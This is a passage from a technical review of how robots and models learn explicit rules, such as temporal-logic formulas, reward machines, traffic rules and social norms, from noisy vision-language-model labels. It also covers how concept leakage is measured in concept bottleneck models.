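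With `F`, the same errors can make a violation look like compliance. If a guest keeps her boots on for 200 frames and the detector has an independent 2% chance of wrongly reporting `shoes_off` in each frame, there is a 98% chance that she appears to have followed the rule. Longer recordings therefore make false alarms more likely for "never" rules and missed violations more likely for "eventually" rules. An automaton that tracks an agent's progress, as in RM-VLM, has a similar problem, because one false detection can move it on to the next stage of the task.

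In practice errors aren't independent from frame to frame. A dark rug that looks like a pair of shoes will look like one in every frame, and ViPlan's models tended to repeat their mistakes on an unchanged picture. The chance of at least one false alarm in 200 similar frames is therefore lower than 98%, but a false alarm that does occur persists across many frames.

For brief, scattered errors there is a simple remedy, which is to require several frames in a row:

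`G(NOT (shoes_on_carpet AND X shoes_on_carpet AND X X shoes_on_carpet))`

If errors are independent and occur in 2% of frames, three false reports in a row appear in fewer than 0.2% of 200-frame recordings. The rule stays readable, but it misses anyone who crosses a corner of the carpet in under three frames, and it does not prevent the errors caused by the rug.

### Learners that tolerate misclassified traces

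*Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021), by Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, allows the learned formula to misclassify some traces. It uses a MaxSAT solver. Hard constraints, which must all hold, ensure that the formula is well formed. Soft constraints, which may fail, require it to classify each trace correctly, and the solver satisfies as many of these as it can. The user sets a tolerance, `κ`, and the learner looks for a small formula that classifies at least a share `1 − κ` of the traces correctly, as described in the follow-up *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022). With `κ = 0`, the formula must classify every trace correctly, as in the exact method.

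The method was designed for traces that someone filed under the wrong heading, such as a rude visit marked as acceptable. It can also absorb wrong propositions, because a wrong label that makes the true rule fail looks just like a misfiled trace. In the household example, the true rule appears broken in 1.4 of the 20 visits on average. The chance that it stays within the tolerance is:

| Tolerance | Visits that may fail | True rule acceptable |
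|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 23% |
| 5% | 1 | 59% |
| 10% | 2 | 84% |
| 15% | 3 | 95% |

More data now helps. With 200 visits and a tolerance of 10%, the true rule is acceptable about 96% of the time.

The tolerance has two drawbacks. It can't help with the carpet rule in a long recording, where 98% of the obedient traces appear to break the rule. The learner also can't distinguish a detector's mistake from a real exception. If the household lets a guest with a bad back keep her shoes on, and she accounts for two visits in twenty, a learner with a 10% tolerance will treat her visits as noise, and the formula it learns won't show that an exception is missing.

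### Traces with wrong propositions in them

Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, learn formulas from traces with wrong proposition labels. They assume that each trace has at most `k` wrong labels, where `k` is known. For every recorded trace, their program lists all traces that differ from it in at most `k` labels. A formula fits a positive example if it is true of at least one trace in this group, and a negative example if it is false of at least one. The method also lets a small share of groups fail this test, so it tolerates some misclassified traces.

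The shoe visit has four moments and three propositions, so it has 12 labels. With `k = 1`, its group contains 13 traces: the recorded one and 12 copies, each with one label changed. A false `shoes_at_door` is no longer fatal, because one of the 13 traces doesn't contain it.

But the bound must be small compared with the evidence in a trace. In the simplified example, with one label per proposition per visit, `k = 1` lets the true rule fit every visit. The opposite rule, that visitors keep their shoes on when there are shoes by the door, then fits every visit too, because changing one label is always enough. Longer traces, in which a guest is in socks for many frames, would distinguish the two rules.

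Fahim and colleagues tested the method on an air-conditioning system with three propositions. The true rule was `G((hot AND occupied) implies X ac_on)`, meaning that whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next moment. They corrupted the traces in four ways. In three cases the method learned `G(ac_on implies occupied)`, which reverses the implication and omits temperature. In the fourth it learned a convoluted formula that also omits temperature. The MaxSAT learner did worse, with formulas such as `X hot`. When the researchers required it to use `ac_on` and `occupied`, as they had required of their own method, its results came close to their method's, and in one case it found the same formula.

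The method recovered none of six further formulas exactly, but it found parts of the temporal structure in five. For example, it learned `G(x1 implies x0)` instead of `G(x1 implies G x0)`. Fahim and colleagues call the results preliminary and argue that the learned formulas are closer to the truth than those of earlier methods, which seems fair. But someone reading `G(ac_on implies occupied)` would find it sensible and have no reason to suspect that the real rule was about heat.

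This approach also seems hard to scale to video. The tests used bounds of 1 to 4, but a 200-frame recording with three propositions has 600 labels, about 12 of which are wrong at an error rate of 2%. About 4 × 10^24 traces differ from it in exactly 12 labels, far too many to list. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* avoids a full list by sampling a limited number of definite traces from each noisy one.

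The methods differ in which errors they were built for:

| Method | Traces in the wrong class | Wrong propositions in a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | Not tolerated | Not tolerated |
| MaxSAT | Tolerated up to a set share | Tolerated only if few traces end up misclassified |
| Fahim and colleagues | Tolerated up to a set share | Tolerated up to `k` per trace |

None of these three uses the detector's own confidence, although NSVS-TL and NeuS-QA keep it in their automata. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, come close to what would be needed to use it. Their tool, PriTL, learns formulas with probabilities, such as "with a probability of at least 0.9, the agent gets coffee and later reaches the office", from Markov chains sorted into positive and negative examples. NeuS-QA builds the same kind of model from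 a video. They designed PriTL for systems that behave randomly, and their tests compare strategies of trained agents and variants of a protocol.

In principle, PriTL could learn the shoe custom from one automaton per recorded visit, with the detector's uncertainty included. The automata would first need a better model of time. If they treat frames as independent, they give a guest who scores 0.02 for `shoes_off` in each of 200 frames a 98% chance of having taken her shoes off at some point.

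## Task rules, traffic rules and social norms

A robot often doesn't have to learn a rule from recordings, because someone can state it as an instruction or a law. The robot then has to translate the words into logic and label the images. Household customs are harder because hosts rarely state them and disapproval is harder to label than a block on a table.

### From an instruction to a reward machine

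RM-VLM, the system by Parac and Ardon, starts from a task described in plain English. In one of its simulated worlds, a room contains three balls and three boxes. The agent has to pick up the red, blue and green balls in that order and must never pick up a box. Objects vanish when the agent picks them up, so a picture of the room at the end shows which ones are gone but not in what order, and the reward has to depend on what happened earlier.

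A reward machine supplies this memory. It has a set of states, one of which is the start, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of current state and true propositions. It also gives a reward for each move between states. Some states can end the task, in success or failure. For the ball task, the machine looks like this:

| Current state | The agent picks up | Next state |
|---|---|---|
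| Start | the red ball | Red done |
| Red done | the blue ball | Blue done |
| Blue done | the green ball | Success |
| Any of these | a box | Failure |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged. Picking up the green ball therefore completes the task in one state and achieves nothing in the other two.

Google's 31-billion-parameter language model Gemma 4 reads all the task descriptions for an environment and writes one list of propositions. For each task, it then writes a small state machine for every part that the agent can do independently, and a program combines these machines. When the model wrote the whole machine at once, it failed every time on three of the four robot-arm tasks, which allow several orders. With the task split up, its machines matched an expert's in all 120 runs when it was given the expert's propositions, and in 114 when it used its own. The six failures were malformed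 machines, for example with one event leading to two different states. A program can find such faults without knowing the task.

The prompt limits the model to propositions that the tasks need, whereas pix2pred prompts its model for synonyms and antonyms. An instruction already names what matters, so there is less to search for. All but one of the 173 propositions the model wrote appeared in at least one machine.

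### A noisy detector with known error rates

Gemma also labels the recorded episodes, usually with a separate question for each proposition. For the ball task, it identifies the frame where an object disappears, and a program then shifts that frame to the nearest pickup action within four frames. These labels were almost perfect. The robot-arm scene, which has a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube, was harder to label.

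| Proposition | VLM accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer is unlocked | 98.3% | 48.2% |
| Window is unlocked | 97.0% | 45.5% |
| Drawer is open | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| Window is fully open | 59.0% | 63.9% |
| Cube is in the drawer | 99.3% | 83.0% |

Locks are easy because a locked handle is red. For the open window, a constant "no" would be more accurate than the VLM.

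RM-VLM deals with such labels by keeping a probability for each state of the machine, which the paper calls a belief. After each new label, it updates the belief as follows, where `u` is the old state, `u'` the new one and `L` a possible set of true propositions:

`belief(u')` is proportional to the sum of `belief(u) × P(L | u) × P(reported label | L)`

The sum runs over every old state `u` and every `L` that would move the machine from `u` to `u'`. `P(L | u)` is how plausible the true propositions `L` are in state `u`. The last factor comes from how often the VLM reports each proposition when it is true and when it is false.

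The paper works through an example on a grid of 64 cells, six of which hold a colored circle or triangle. The agent has to reach a red object. Suppose the VLM catches 90% of true propositions, wrongly reports 5% of false ones, and now reports "red" but no shape. Every object has both a color and a shape, so the report must contain a mistake. There are two main explanations:

- The cell is empty and "red" is a false report. This has a weight of 58/64 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 0.037.
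- The cell holds a red object and the VLM missed its shape. This has a weight of 2/64 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³, or about 0.002.

The belief that the agent hasn't reached a red object is then 94%. A system that treated the label as true would have marked the task as finished. If the VLM outputs "red" and "circle" together, the belief that the agent has arrived is 84%.

A language model can write the plausibilities from a description of the scene, for example that a locked drawer can't open. The hallway robot could use the same kind of knowledge, since nobody takes off their shoes in the hallway before coming in. The reward for a step is the change in the total reward expected under the belief, so an uncertain detection gives only part of the reward.

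### How much the belief helps

The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the robot arm completed its task. The baselines in the second column learned without a reward machine. Two of them had a VLM judge the whole task from images, and the third copied the recorded behaviour.

| Task | Best baseline | Labels trusted | Belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 73 | 59 | 98 | 98 |
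| Close both and lock them | 10 | 16 | 53 | 97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 6 | 84 | 87 | 86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 2 | 53 | 73 | 72 |

The arm learned to open the window almost perfectly, which is surprising with labels this bad. The accurate lock labels presumably explain much of this success, because the window can open only after the arm unlocks it. The belief version also used machines with extra states for the locks, so its gain over trusted labels doesn't come only from probabilities. On the task of closing the drawer and the window, which depends on the worst labels, the belief version narrowed the gap by less than half. With another learning algorithm and the same rewards, success on that task rose to 92%, but it fell on both cube tasks.

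On the grid, where the VLM's labels were nearly perfect, the researchers flipped true labels at random. When they flipped 2% of them in the hardest task, a machine that treated the labels as correct was in the wrong state at some point in 46% of episodes. The agent succeeded 55% of the time with this machine, compared with 79% when it used the belief.

The update treats each new label as independent evidence, so a VLM that makes the same mistake about the window in fifty frames could still push the belief far in the wrong direction. The update also needs the VLM's error rates, which Parac and Ardon estimated from episodes with true labels, so a small amount of labelled data is still necessary. Assuming half the true error rate did no harm. Assuming double the rate did almost no harm with 2% of labels flipped, but with 5% flipped it reduced success from 52% to zero.

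The success rates also don't cover the whole process from a sentence to a trained agent. For training, the researchers used propositions, machines and plausibilities written by an expert, and they tested the language model's versions separately. Those versions were so close to the expert's that using them would probably lower the success rates only slightly. However, the baselines received only the instruction, so part of RM-VLM's lead comes from the expert's work.

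The VLM is too slow to run at every step, so the finished system uses a small network, trained to reproduce the VLM's labels, as its detector. A person can read the whole reward machine and see that the detector labeled the drawer open, but to find out why, they would have to examine a network that was itself trained on another network's labels.

### The Highway Code as a reward

Traffic law is also written down, but much of it depends on the driver's judgment. Rule 125 of the UK Highway Code advises drivers to adapt their speed to the conditions but gives no formula for doing so. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026), Dagda, Asodia and colleagues supplied the formulas and used them to train a driving model.

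The driving model receives a camera image, the car's speed and other measurements, and a navigation instruction. It returns a throttle and a steering value. It first learned to imitate an automated driver in CARLA, a driving simulator, from about 20,000 images, and then improved by reinforcement learning:

1. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which the researchers left unchanged, turns the image into a list of true-or-false predicates, such as whether the road is wet. The researchers drew up the list by hand from the Highway Code. The prompt includes consistency rules, for example that the road surface can have only one condition.
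2. PyReason, a logic engine, derives from the predicates which rules apply and how strict they are.
3. The driving model proposes four actions, and a simple model of the car's motion predicts where each would lead.
4. Each applicable rule scores an action +1 if the action satisfies it and −1 if it doesn't. The reward is the average score plus a small bonus for satisfied rules, minus a penalty for departing from what the automated driver did.

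The rules cover speed, following distance and giving way to people at junctions and crossings. The required following distance is

`base distance × max(traffic factor, visibility factor, road factor, vehicle factor)`

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base distance is 40 metres, the factor for a wet road is 2 and the factor for fog is 1.5. On a wet road the car must then keep 80 metres, with or without fog, because only the largest factor counts. A driving instructor might well object to that rule, and would not need to know any machine learning to do so. If there is fog and the VLM labels the wet road as dry, the requirement drops to 60 metres.

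The table shows how often the driving model satisfied each rule in the test images where the rule applied. I converted the paper's average scores to percentages.

| Rule | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 96% | 100% |
| Following distance | 87% | 90% |
| Giving way | 0% | 100% |

The overall pass rate rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. The model with the lower rate never slowed down for pedestrians when it should have, but this wasn't visible in the overall rate, which is a good reason to report each rule separately.

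It is less clear what the improvement means on a road. Dagda and colleagues appear to score the model with the same VLM labels they used to train it, and they don't report how accurate those labels are. If the VLM overlooks a pedestrian, the rule about giving way doesn't apply to that image, so neither the reward nor the test counts a violation. CARLA provides the true road conditions and pedestrian distances, so checking the labels against them would have been fairly easy.

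The result on icy roads is one reason to want that comparison. The speed rule improved most there, with the pass rate rising from 43.6% to 100%, but the paper describes the recorded weather as clear or rainy. The ice may come from a part of the data that the paper doesn't describe, or the VLM may have labelled some wet roads as icy. If it did, the car learned to slow down on roads that the VLM labels as icy, whether or not they are.

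Driving more slowly also helps satisfy all three rules, and the reward includes nothing for reaching the destination. The best version braked in 38.7% of the straight-driving cases, compared with about 30% for the other two. The tests used recorded images, so the car never had to complete a journey. A person who reads the three rules can predict that the car will be too cautious and suggest a fourth rule to prevent it.

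### Driving predicates computed from measurements

Many traffic predicates don't need a VLM if the vehicles' positions are known. Chouai, Okumus and Kugele (2026), in *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics*, define 83 predicates by explicit formulas. For example, `near` is true if the gap between two road users is more than 2 metres and at most 5. For `crossesInFrontOf`, a program extends a line 10 metres ahead of each road user and checks whether the lines meet and some further conditions hold. The minimum following distance comes from a United Nations regulation, which requires a gap of about 1.6 seconds, or 27 metres, at just under 60 km/h.

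These definitions specify exactly what counts as close, unlike ViPlan's questions about `nextto`. To test them, the researchers hand-labelled cases from 200 traffic scenarios in each of two driving datasets. The formulas reached average F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.93 on the two datasets. The scores were 0.99 on both for queuing behind another vehicle, and 0.88 and 0.90 for yielding.

These scores measure how well a formula captures a word, so they can't be compared with a VLM's accuracy on pictures. The formulas received positions, speeds and maps from the datasets, and the people judged each case from a bird's-eye drawing of the same data. Even with this nearly perfect information, a formula for "yields" differs from human judgement in a noticeable share of cases, and the researchers had excluded the 2% to 3% of cases that they found ambiguous. A system that works from camera images would also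 make perception errors. Chouai and colleagues leave the use of camera images to future work.

They also gave the predicates to a VLM as text, along with the images, and asked it questions about traffic. Its accuracy on traffic lights rose from 53% to 72%, compared with 63% when it received the raw measurements. The predicates made no difference on questions about weather and lighting, because none of the 83 describes the weather. Without images, the VLM's answers to these questions were no better than chance.

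Programs can combine code and a VLM, as VisualPredicator's do, using formulas to calculate distances and the VLM to detect rain. The system by Dagda and colleagues already works roughly this way, since it takes speeds and following distances from the simulator. Auditors could then concentrate on the few predicates that come from a VLM. They would struggle to read everything else, as a single scenario of 41 frames produced 741,311 statements.

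### What VLMs make of social scenes

Social rules need propositions such as "she wants to be left alone", whose truth no formula over positions can determine. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether VLMs can choose appropriate behaviour from first-person videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the person with the camera could, for example, help or keep a safe distance. Each of the benchmark's 1,853 questions offers five actions and five justifications, and an answer counts as correct only if the model picks both the best action and the best justification.

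The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 53.7% right, while people got 92.4%. Without the video, the model scored 22.1%, slightly below the score for always choosing the same option. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

Rezaei and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions and sorted the mistakes. More than 70% were mistakes about norms, such as choosing behaviour that makes no sense in the situation or putting the wrong norm first. Fewer than 25% came from misreading the scene. This seems encouraging for rule learning, because it suggests that the VLM could describe the scene, which it does well, and explicit rules could make the judgement. But the sorting relied on the models' written reasoning, which may leave out things they misread. The annotators were also all from the United States, and Rezaei and colleagues warn that norms differ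 between cultures. For example, cultures differ on whether to take off one's shoes.

A study with a real robot gives a less favourable picture of the descriptions. Bu, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, drove a remote-controlled rubbish bin around a university café for five days and recorded how people reacted. They then replayed some of the recordings to an automatic system:

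1. A small classifier looks for people who turn their heads towards the robot. If the robot comes within 1.2 metres of someone who hasn't looked at it, that also counts as a trigger.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash watches a few seconds of video around that moment and writes a log of the person's behaviour with times. It does this five times.
3. The system merges the five logs, either by majority or by having the VLM check contradictions against the video. From the result, the VLM decides whether the robot should approach, leave or wait for a clearer signal.

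Waiting for a trigger reduced the number of clips sent to the VLM from 487 to 129. An expert judged the 108 usable clips triggered by a glance. Both merging methods produced 65 logs (60%) that matched what the person had done. The robot's chosen action was right in 80 cases with the majority method and 79 with the other.

At least 14 of the right actions therefore came with a wrong log. Bu and colleagues observe that the five logs can differ on details, such as a brief glance, while agreeing on what the person wants. That is fine for a robot that only has to decide whether to approach, but a system that learns rules from the logs would base them on those details. The logs are also weaker as explanations, since a reader may find a plausible reason for the action that isn't what happened. The judgement came from one expert who had also helped to label the original recordings, and the setting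 was a single café.

The best model on EgoNormia was also Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the difference between the two results probably comes more from the material than from the model. A person stuck in the mud is easy to see, while a café customer may show a lack of interest only by looking away for half a second.

### Learning a norm from penalties

In these two studies, the VLM has to know the norms already. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether models can learn a norm they can't have known. A newcomer enters a small grid world, such as a café or a clothing shop, where 6 to 10 agents, including the newcomer, each pursue their own goals. A hidden norm applies to everyone. It might forbid one of the exits, make people queue in a zigzag, or reserve certain seats for people with a certain shirt color. The 50 norms are arbitrary so that a model can't rely on its knowledge of ordinary manners.

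An agent can always break the norm, but when it does, a red X that everyone can see appears on it for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. After each step, it writes in a sentence what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. The newcomer then uses its final sentence as a guide in new situations, where the shortest route always breaks the norm. It succeeds only if it completes its task without breaking the norm.

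The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best model tested succeeded in 55.3% of the episodes. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after being penalised themselves, but they made poor use of the penalties that others received. This is a serious weakness for a household robot, because it would have to offend its hosts to learn their norms.

Penalties matter because behaviour alone can't distinguish a forbidden action from an unpopular one. If no visitor ever sits in the armchair by the window, it may be reserved for the grandfather, or it may be uncomfortable. If one visitor sits there and gets a sharp look, a robot that recognizes the look can learn that sitting there is forbidden.

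Recognition is not a problem in NormGym, because the environment reports every agent's position and action as text and marks every violation, and only violations, with an X. The models therefore have difficulty inferring the norms from these reports. A rule learner that searches systematically, such as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's, might do better at this, though theirs can only choose among norms written in advance.

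### Sanction, permission and context

To learn the shoe custom from video, a system would have to learn the rule from what people do, express it in a logical form that the household can read, and use a model to label the propositions. None of these systems does all three.

| System | Learns the rule from behaviour | Rule in logical form | A model labels the propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-VLM | No, a language model translates an instruction | Yes | Yes |
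| Dagda and colleagues | No, people formalized the Highway Code | Yes | Yes |
| Bu and colleagues | No, the VLM relies on what it already knows | No | Yes |
| NormGym's newcomers | Yes | No, a sentence in English | No, the environment reports them |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Yes | Yes | No, the simulation supplies them |

Someone may have already combined the three parts elsewhere, since each works separately in some form. But a combined system would also need labels for three things that these systems either are given or lack.

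Sanctions are rare, which makes them hard to detect reliably. Suppose a host visibly objects in 2 of 50 visits. A detector that catches 80% of real objections and falsely reports an objection in 5% of the other visits will report, on average, 1.6 real objections and 2.4 false ones. Most of the evidence for the norm would then be wrong, even though the detector is right on about 94% of visits. Hosts also often say nothing when a visitor behaves badly, so the absence of an objection doesn't show that the visitor behaved well.

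Images usually don't show whether someone has permission. A guest in boots looks the same whether or not the host has told her to keep them on. The host may have told her at the door, or by telephone the day before. EgoNormia's tests use video without sound, which Rezaei and colleagues note as a limitation, so even spoken permission given at the door would be missing.

Whom a norm applies to depends on context. NormGym marks social groups by shirt color, and the agents in the simulation by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan have roles such as cleaner. People in a real household have no such markers. If a household lets tradespeople keep their shoes on, its robot needs a label for `tradesperson`, which a VLM would probably base on work clothes and a toolbox. The robot would then wrongly exempt a friend who comes to dinner straight from a building site.

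## Do the labels mean what their names say?

Checking whether a label like `tradesperson` matches what its name suggests requires images that people have already labelled correctly. Several such datasets, with labels for each concept or attribute, exist for concept bottleneck models. In April 2025, Debole and colleagues used three of them to test what happens when a VLM labels the images instead of experts, using the same vocabulary.

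### Birds, faces and colored shapes

The first collection, CUB, has photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as `buff throat`, and the model has to name the species. CelebA has photographs of celebrities with 39 attributes, such as `eyeglasses` and `goatee`, and the model has to predict whether the person is male or female. Shapes3d has computer-generated scenes with one object each. Its 42 attributes cover the colors of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size and shape. The model has to predict whether the object is a red pill.

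Three VLMs labelled the images: CLIP; Grounding DINO, which looks for the part of a picture that fits a phrase; and LLaVA-Phi3, which answers yes or no. The table gives precision (the percentage of the VLM's positive labels that are right), then recall (the percentage of the true attributes that it finds).

| VLM | Birds | Faces | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53 / 58 | 58 / 65 | 32 / 30 |
| Grounding DINO | 97 / 90 | 56 / 54 | 18 / 64 |
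| LLaVA-Phi3 | 92 / 66 | 69 / 67 | 13 / 13 |

Most people would find the shapes easiest and `buff throat` hardest. Debole and colleagues suspect that the VLMs did poorly on the shapes because their training data included few similar pictures. Each scene has exactly one floor color, wall color, object color, size and shape. If the figures are plain averages over the attributes, picking one of each at random would give about 12% precision and recall, so LLaVA's results were close to chance.

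The labels for faces were also poor, even though the images are photographs. Some of the mistakes are probably differences of opinion, since the vocabulary includes `attractive` and `big nose`.

Two details of the method probably make the VLMs look better than they are. CLIP returns scores, so Debole and colleagues trained a small classifier for each attribute to turn the scores into yes or no, presumably using expert labels that a real user wouldn't have. LLaVA's prompt began by naming the image's class, so the model could answer many questions about a bird's throat from the species name alone.

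All three VLMs are old. CLIP dates from 2021, and the other two are small models from 2023 and 2024. Debole and colleagues left out larger ones, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, because their cost means that builders of concept bottleneck models rarely use them. A current VLM would almost certainly label the colored shapes better, but it is harder to guess how much it would improve on `big nose`.

### Right answers from wrong labels

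Debole and colleagues then trained complete models on these labels, each with a linear last layer. Two of them use CLIP. LaBo feeds CLIP's scores straight into the last layer, while LF-CBM first trains a detector to reproduce them. In each cell below, the first number is the F1 score of the final answer and the second measures the quality of the predicted attributes. A perfect model would score 1 on both.

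| Source of the labels | Birds | Faces | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.66 / 0.43 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, used directly (LaBo) | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.76 / 0.31 |
| CLIP, reproduced by a detector (LF-CBM) | 0.68 / 0.25 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.96 / 0.31 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.60 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.52 / 0.24 |

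The April 2025 paper calls the second number the area under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5. Many of the values are far below that, which would mean that the detectors were reliably wrong. For LaBo on the shapes, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.72, compared with 0.31 in the 2025 paper. The 2025 numbers look more like the area under a precision-recall curve, for which guessing gives the share of attributes that are true (between 14% and 22% in these collections). If so, most of the VLM-trained detectors were somewhat better than guessing and much worse than the experts.

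A model can give good answers even when its attributes are bad, so a developer who checks only final accuracy wouldn't notice the problem. On the faces, every model trained on VLM labels matched or beat the final accuracy of the one trained on expert labels, although the VLM-trained models' attributes were much worse. On the shapes, LF-CBM identified red pills almost perfectly, even though its labels for `red object` and `pill shaped object` come from CLIP, which labelled the shapes badly.

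Part of the explanation for the bird results is that all the models except LaBo used a network already trained to recognize these 200 species. The detector for `buff throat` therefore starts from features that nearly identify the bird, and the linear layer can recover the species from a set of attribute scores whether or not they describe the throat. LaBo, which did not use such a network, got 0.27.

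A large vocabulary can also hide the problem. The developers of these models had reported better results on the birds using much longer lists of attributes written by a language model (LaBo used over 2,000, compared with the experts' 112). Those lists included "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and several descriptions of birdsong, which a photograph can't show. Debole and colleagues suspect that a long list helps because more numbers carry more information about the species, even if the attributes are meaningless.

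### What "young" can carry

Leakage is information in an attribute's score that helps predict the final answer but isn't part of the attribute's meaning. Debole and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a man whose picture contains the name of a basketball team. The model encodes the team's name in its score for `young`, which helps the last layer predict "male". A user who asks for an explanation learns that the man's youth counted towards the answer but can't discover the role of the team's name.

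To measure leakage, they start from attributes that should be almost useless for the task. Whether a person is young says little about their sex, so if the predicted `young` turns out to be a good guide to sex, it must contain something else. The measure, LEAK, works like this:

1. Order the attributes by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first.
2. Take the first `ℓ` attributes. Train one simple classifier to predict the answer from their true values, and another to predict it from the detector's output.
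3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's to get `gap_ℓ`.
4. Repeat this for every `ℓ` from 1 to the number of attributes, `k`. Count negative gaps as zero and take the average.
5. Divide by `Z`, which is 1 minus the average F1 score of the classifiers that used true values. This is the largest average gap possible, so LEAK lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only three attributes.

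| Attributes used | F1 from true values | F1 from predicted values | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| `young` | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| `young`, `smiling` | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| `young`, `smiling`, `lipstick` | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.18 and `Z` is 0.33, so LEAK is 0.55. The predicted attributes closed more than half of the distance between the true attributes' performance and perfect performance.

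LEAK can be too high or too low. It compares graded scores with true-or-false labels, so it counts some information that arguably belongs to the attribute. For example, a `receding hairline` score of 0.95 may mean that the hairline has receded a lot, which the label "true" doesn't convey. LEAK also misses predicted labels that are wrong but still encode the answer. On the birds, the true attributes are enough to identify the species, so predictions that carry less information about the species get a LEAK of about zero, even if they have little to do with beaks and throats.

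### Leakage and entanglement in the three collections

A related problem is entanglement, in which one predicted attribute carries information about several true ones. To measure it, Debole and colleagues train a further model to predict the true attributes from the predicted ones and record how much each prediction contributes to each true attribute. A disentanglement score of 1 means that each prediction is informative about only one true attribute, and 0 means that each is equally informative about all of them. In a vocabulary of 39 attributes, a prediction for `bangs` that was equally informative about bangs and blond hair would score 0.81. A score of 0.28 corresponds to a prediction that is equally informative about roughly 14 attributes.

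Each cell gives LEAK first and disentanglement second.

| Source of the labels | Birds | Faces | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.41 / 0.74 | 0.18 / 0.99 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.02 / 0.27 | 0.99 / 0.39 | 0.14 / 0.20 |
| CLIP, used directly | 0.01 / 0.18 | 0.42 / 0.28 | 0.81 / 0.28 |
| CLIP, reproduced by a detector | 0.01 / 0.19 | 0.53 / 0.29 | 0.64 / 0.28 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.02 / 0.60 | 0.92 / 0.21 | 0.06 / 0.24 |

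The results are clearer for disentanglement, where the experts' labels did best on every dataset. The only VLM that came close was Grounding DINO on the birds, where its labels were good. In the model trained on LLaVA's labels for faces, `goatee` and `wearing lipstick` were among the most entangled attributes.

The LEAK results are more mixed. On the shapes, models trained on labels from either CLIP model leak heavily, which fits their good answers from poor labels. Models trained on LLaVA or Grounding DINO labels leak little because they barely learned the task. On the faces, even expert labels produce a LEAK of 0.41, much of it from two attributes, `big lips` and `bald`. So VLM labels aren't the only cause of leakage, although on the faces the models trained on them leaked at least as much as the one trained on expert labels.

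LLaVA's 0.99 on the faces may come from its prompt. If the class named in the prompt was "male" or "female", LLaVA received the answer before the question about lipstick, and its labels would follow that answer rather than the face. Debole and colleagues don't make this connection. Prompts that ask a VLM to label training data should not include the answer.

### Scores and true-or-false labels

Most of these models pass scores to the last layer. Many rule learners, including pix2pred and Vision-Language Programs, use only true or false, which makes leakage harder. If the basketball shirt raises the score for `young` from 0.71 to 0.74, a linear layer can use the difference, but a rule learner that rounds the scores gets "true" for both.

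In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) show that a model's final answers can depend on the decimals in its attribute scores, even when every score rounds to the correct label. They trained two models on colored shapes, and both got every rounded attribute and every final answer right. They then replaced the predicted scores with the true values, 0 or 1. One model still matched a classifier trained on the true values, but the other fell 67 percentage points short of it. The second model had been trained with far more weight on the final answer than on the attributes.

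Their own measure of leakage uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an attribute `c`, its prediction `ĉ` and the answer `y`, it is

`CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)`

where `I` is mutual information and `H(y)` is the uncertainty about the answer to begin with. The score is positive if the prediction says more about the answer than the true attribute does. For models that pass on only true or false, the average score was close to zero in every collection they tried. Across eight collections, CTL also tracked the loss of accuracy after corrections better than an older impurity score did. Debole and colleagues had used a version of that older score, and Parisini and colleagues found it well above zero even in models that pass on only true or false.

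These tests don't prove that true-or-false labels from a VLM are safe. The detector learned from ground-truth labels, separately from the last layer, so it had no chance to learn the answer. A VLM's mistakes can correlate with the answer even if each label is a plain yes or no.

Suppose the task is to predict sex from photographs in which half the people are men and half of each sex are young. A detector labels age correctly, except that it also marks as `young` the one in five older men who wear basketball shirts. The detector then labels 60% of the men and 50% of the women `young`. Leakage is 0.007 by Parisini and colleagues' measure. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) instead defines leakage as `I(y; ĉ | c)`, the information the predicted label gives about the answer when the true attribute is already known. By that definition it is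 0.054 bits, about seven times as much, because every older person labelled `young` is a man. A rule learner could exploit this with the rule that anyone labelled both `young` and `gray_hair` is male, though that rule would look odd to a reader.

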